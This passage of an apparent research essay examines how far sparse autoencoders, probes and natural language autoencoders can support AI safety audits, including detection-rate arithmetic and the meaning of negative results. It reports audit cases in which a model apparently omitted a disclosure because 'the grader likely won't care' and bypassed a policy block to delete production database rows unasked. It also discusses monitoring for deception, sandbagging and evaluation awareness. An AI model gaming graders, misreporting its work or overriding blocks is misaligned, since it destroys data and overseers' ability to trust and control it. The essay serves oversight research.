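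Training a model together with an SAE carries the same risk. The SAE's loss becomes part of the model's objective, which rewards the model for activations that a few latents can reconstruct. A good reconstruction would show that the training worked, but would not be evidence about models trained without it. The model could also keep dense information that is too weak to affect the squared error much. Running the model on the reconstructions would show whether it relies on that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups this kind of feature-sparse training with weight-sparse training as ways to make a model interpretable by design.

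Some ordinary models are sparse by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router leaves most of the neurons unused on any one token. Arora and colleagues suggest that such designs, and the gated neurons of recent models, may be making networks sparser even though interpretability wasn't the goal. A mixture-of-experts model's sparsity belongs to the network itself, unlike an SAE's, because the model computes its answer using only the chosen experts. But the designers fixed the number of experts per token in advance, so this sparsity isn't evidence that training tends to produce sparse solutions.

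Removing activations from a finished model tests more directly how sparse ordinary training leaves it, because the model wasn't trained to pass that test. The dense models that inneratom-ai tested this way are only moderately sparse. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed, on average, more than a fifth of its neurons on each token. That average comes from ordinary text, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this research was originally meant to explain and anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A neuron that hardly affects the average loss could still matter a lot on the few prompts where a model misbehaves.

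## What can oversight rely on if sparsity is partly imposed by the tool?

AI developers already inspect their models' activations when they assess whether a model is safe to release. Most of these inspections need far less than a complete sparse description of the network. A latent that reliably detects deception is useful even if much of the activation is dense. But an auditor who uses a sparse dictionary to conclude that a model contains nothing dangerous is assuming that the dictionary is nearly complete.

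### Internal features in recent audits

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an experiment on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of this recognition and measured the effect on its behaviour, including in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic also probed for the same representations.

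Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two months later, it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card, the researchers trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. *Section 4b*, another part of the summary, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. The pipeline flagged transcripts with 99th-percentile activations of latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded).

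If the threshold is the 99th percentile of a latent's activations on the sampled transcripts, about 1% of those transcripts will pass it however the model behaves. Similarly, a TopK SAE returns k latents because k is set in advance. It still makes sense to read the flagged transcripts, but their number isn't evidence of how often the model misbehaves.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described an audit that used a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the NLA from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy turns an activation into a text description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

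An NLA has no dictionary and no L0, but it also imposes a kind of sparsity, because its descriptions are short and can mention only a few things however much the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their main audit findings with independent methods.

These uses make quite different assumptions:

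| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Suppressing a representation to see what changes | The direction influences behaviour |
| Probing for a known concept | A linear function of the activation can detect it |
| Flagging transcripts by a latent's activity | The latent responds to most cases of the concept |
| Describing activations in text | A short description can hold what matters |
| Concluding that nothing dangerous is present | The dictionary covers rare features, and the reconstruction error hides nothing important |

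Only the last use needs something close to a complete sparse code.

### When the tool finds something

For the Opus 5 audit, Anthropic gave an AI investigator the NLA's descriptions of transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one transcript, the model was checking expenses and noticed that a receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would include both charges and note the overlap. The NLA's description of the same tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

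In another transcript, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a production database, and the model worked around the block without asking. The NLA's text from just before the workaround suggested that the model represented the user as having approved, although the user had not. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised an action as destructive or out of scope while taking it. A developer would probably want to fix these two problems differently, but the model's output alone might not be enough to tell them apart.

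Neither finding depends on the activations being sparse. Both would be more convincing with an intervention, such as suppressing the representation of a grader and checking whether the missing note comes back. The activations also came from an earlier snapshot of the model, so some of the findings may not apply to the version that Anthropic released.

When deception is rare, most of the flags from even a good detector can be wrong. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain deception, and a latent is active on 90 of those and on 1% of the others. It flags about 10,090 transcripts, fewer than 1 in 100 of which are deceptive. A flag is therefore weak evidence of deception in any one transcript, but the latent is still an excellent filter, because reviewers can find 90 of the 100 cases by reading about 1% of the transcripts. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure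 the real ones on text that wasn't used to choose the latent.

That text also has to resemble what the monitor will encounter. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using 300 sentences on Gemma-3-27B. Karne picked latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described the content. These latents had two weaknesses that their labels did not indicate. They missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin script, even though a program can convert one script into the other without loss.

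Karne treats the gap between English and Serbian as an upper bound, because the English rewordings were close to the sentences used to pick the latents. The SAEs also had an L0 of only 10 to 20, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test pointed to about 200 for a smaller Gemma model. SAEs with a higher L0 might therefore miss less. Still, a latent labelled "deception" could pass every test in English and work badly in a language that is less common in the model's training data.

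### When the tool finds nothing

An inactive latent is weaker evidence than an active one. The latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short", even though Gemma was using the word's first letter. For a known concept like this, a researcher can at least collect labelled examples and measure how often the latent misses it.

"No dangerous feature is active" is a much broader claim, because it includes features nobody has thought of. Some of these may be rare, and in artificial tests most SAE designs recovered hardly any rare features. Anthropic co-founder Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case it had found about 3% at most. The billion is a guess, and any such count assumes that the network consists of separate features.

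How much reassurance should an auditor take from a search that finds nothing? Let p be the probability, before the search, that a dangerous feature exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p = 10%, then 100 out of 1,000 models have the feature. A search with d = 9% finds the feature in 9 of them and clears the other 91, along with the 900 harmless models. So 91 of the 991 cleared models are dangerous, or 9.2%. With d = 90%, the search clears 910 models, of which 10 are dangerous, or 1.1%.

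| Chance that the search would find the feature | Probability that it exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 9% | 9.2% |
| 43% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

All four detection rates are assumed rather than measured in an audit. The 3% is Amodei's ratio, and the 9% and 43% match the shares of features that different SAEs recovered in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The chance of finding a particular rare feature could be lower than any of these shares, since the SAEs mostly recovered common features.

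For the audit to find the feature, the dictionary has to contain it, the audit's texts have to activate its latent, the latent's label has to be right, and someone has to notice it. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, d is only 66%, and the probability falls from 10% to 3.7%.

Repeating the search helps only if the second search tends to miss different features. Two independent searches with d = 43% would lower the probability to 3.5%. But two SAEs trained on the same text will probably both miss a feature that is rare in that text, in which case the probability stays close to 6%.

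Anthropic often words its negative results with suitable care. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). That describes what a search found and doesn't claim that the model never sandbags.

The audit of Mythos 5.2 scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the definition of a 1 as "the state is absent from the readouts". For 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which means that the awareness was linked in the readouts to something the model chose to do. The other 57% may include cases that the tool missed, because a state can be present in the model without appearing in the readouts. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this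 awareness changes the model's behaviour. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 addressed that question directly, so it would be worth repeating on newer models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, and on the assessment of the current models. Experience with earlier models can lower p before any search begins. If p is already 1%, a search with d = 9% that finds nothing lowers it only to 0.9%, so the low figure may be justified, but the search contributes almost nothing to it.

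### Measuring how much a search would find

Developers can estimate d by planting problems and seeing whether auditors find them. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In a similar test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents with access to an NLA did better than the baselines at investigating a model with planted misalignment.

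Establishing a high detection rate, d, takes many such exercises. If auditors found all of 10 planted flaws, d could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 2.8%. Showing that d is at least 90% would take 29 successes in 29 attempts.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on a single flaw could make the flaw's representation unusually prominent. An estimate from planted flaws is therefore probably optimistic, but it is still much better than no estimate. It also works equally well for SAEs, probes, NLAs and methods that don't look inside the model.

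### What are SAEs for?

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept at the start, and SAEs mostly did worse than simple baselines. SAEs have done better on tasks where the concept is the output, such as finding out what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. Such a concept is unknown only in the sense that the researcher couldn't have named it in advance, and it may be a familiar one. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs in audits to find concepts that bias a model's outputs.

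Their distinction fits the evidence well. Discovery doesn't require a complete dictionary, since an SAE that finds half of the relevant concepts still gives the auditor something to investigate. But the position paper's argument supports using SAEs only to find some unknown concepts, not to show that none are left.

If the target is known and labelled examples are available, a linear probe is usually the better choice, as the near-perfect dense probe for harmful requests suggests. Peng and colleagues mention newer results in which SAEs compare better on known concepts, particularly when cost matters. The two tools also work well in sequence. After an SAE finds an unexpected concept, researchers can collect examples of it, check that it affects the model's behaviour, and train a probe to monitor it. This process doesn't require the rest of the activation to be sparse.

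A more ambitious aim is to account for the whole network. Amodei wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A scan like that would have a high d even for problems nobody had anticipated, so it could justify claims that a problem is absent. It would also be the most affected if the tool imposed sparsity that the network lacked, because the scan could miss anything that didn't fit the assumed form.

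The largest teams have since moved toward nearer-term goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long tried to decompose networks fully into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly, whether or not anyone has a complete dictionary of features.

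These decisions reflect what is useful soon, so they aren't strong evidence that a complete account is impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists complete mechanistic understanding as one of six current research orientations, though it names false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Cammarata argues for studying the network's neurons and circuits directly, without a dictionary.

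### Checks for an audit

The experiments on SAEs support a fairly specific set of checks for anyone who wants to rely on one:

- Repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights, using several random networks if the difference is small.
- Run the same tests on an SAE whose directions stay frozen at random values.
- Train SAEs from several seeds and at a range of L0 values, and check whether the finding survives. Agreement between them makes a finding more credible, but it doesn't rule out a rare feature that all of them miss.
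- Measure false alarms and misses on held-out text, in the languages and situations where the monitor will run.
- Change the latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts, with random latents and a dense direction for comparison. Test groups of latents too, in case they can replace one another like the neurons for "an".
- Report what the reconstruction leaves out. This includes the unexplained variance, with and without the first principal component, and the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For a known concept, a probe trained on the error itself can show whether the SAE has left out information about it.

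A filter that sends transcripts to human reviewers mostly needs the held-out test, and it can work even if the latent has no causal role. An auditor who wants to explain why the model acted as it did also needs the intervention. Even together, these checks don't provide the detection rate, d, needed to support a claim of absence. Auditors who report that they found nothing should therefore give their estimate of d and explain where it came from. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the search lowered a 10% risk to 9.2% or to 1.1%.
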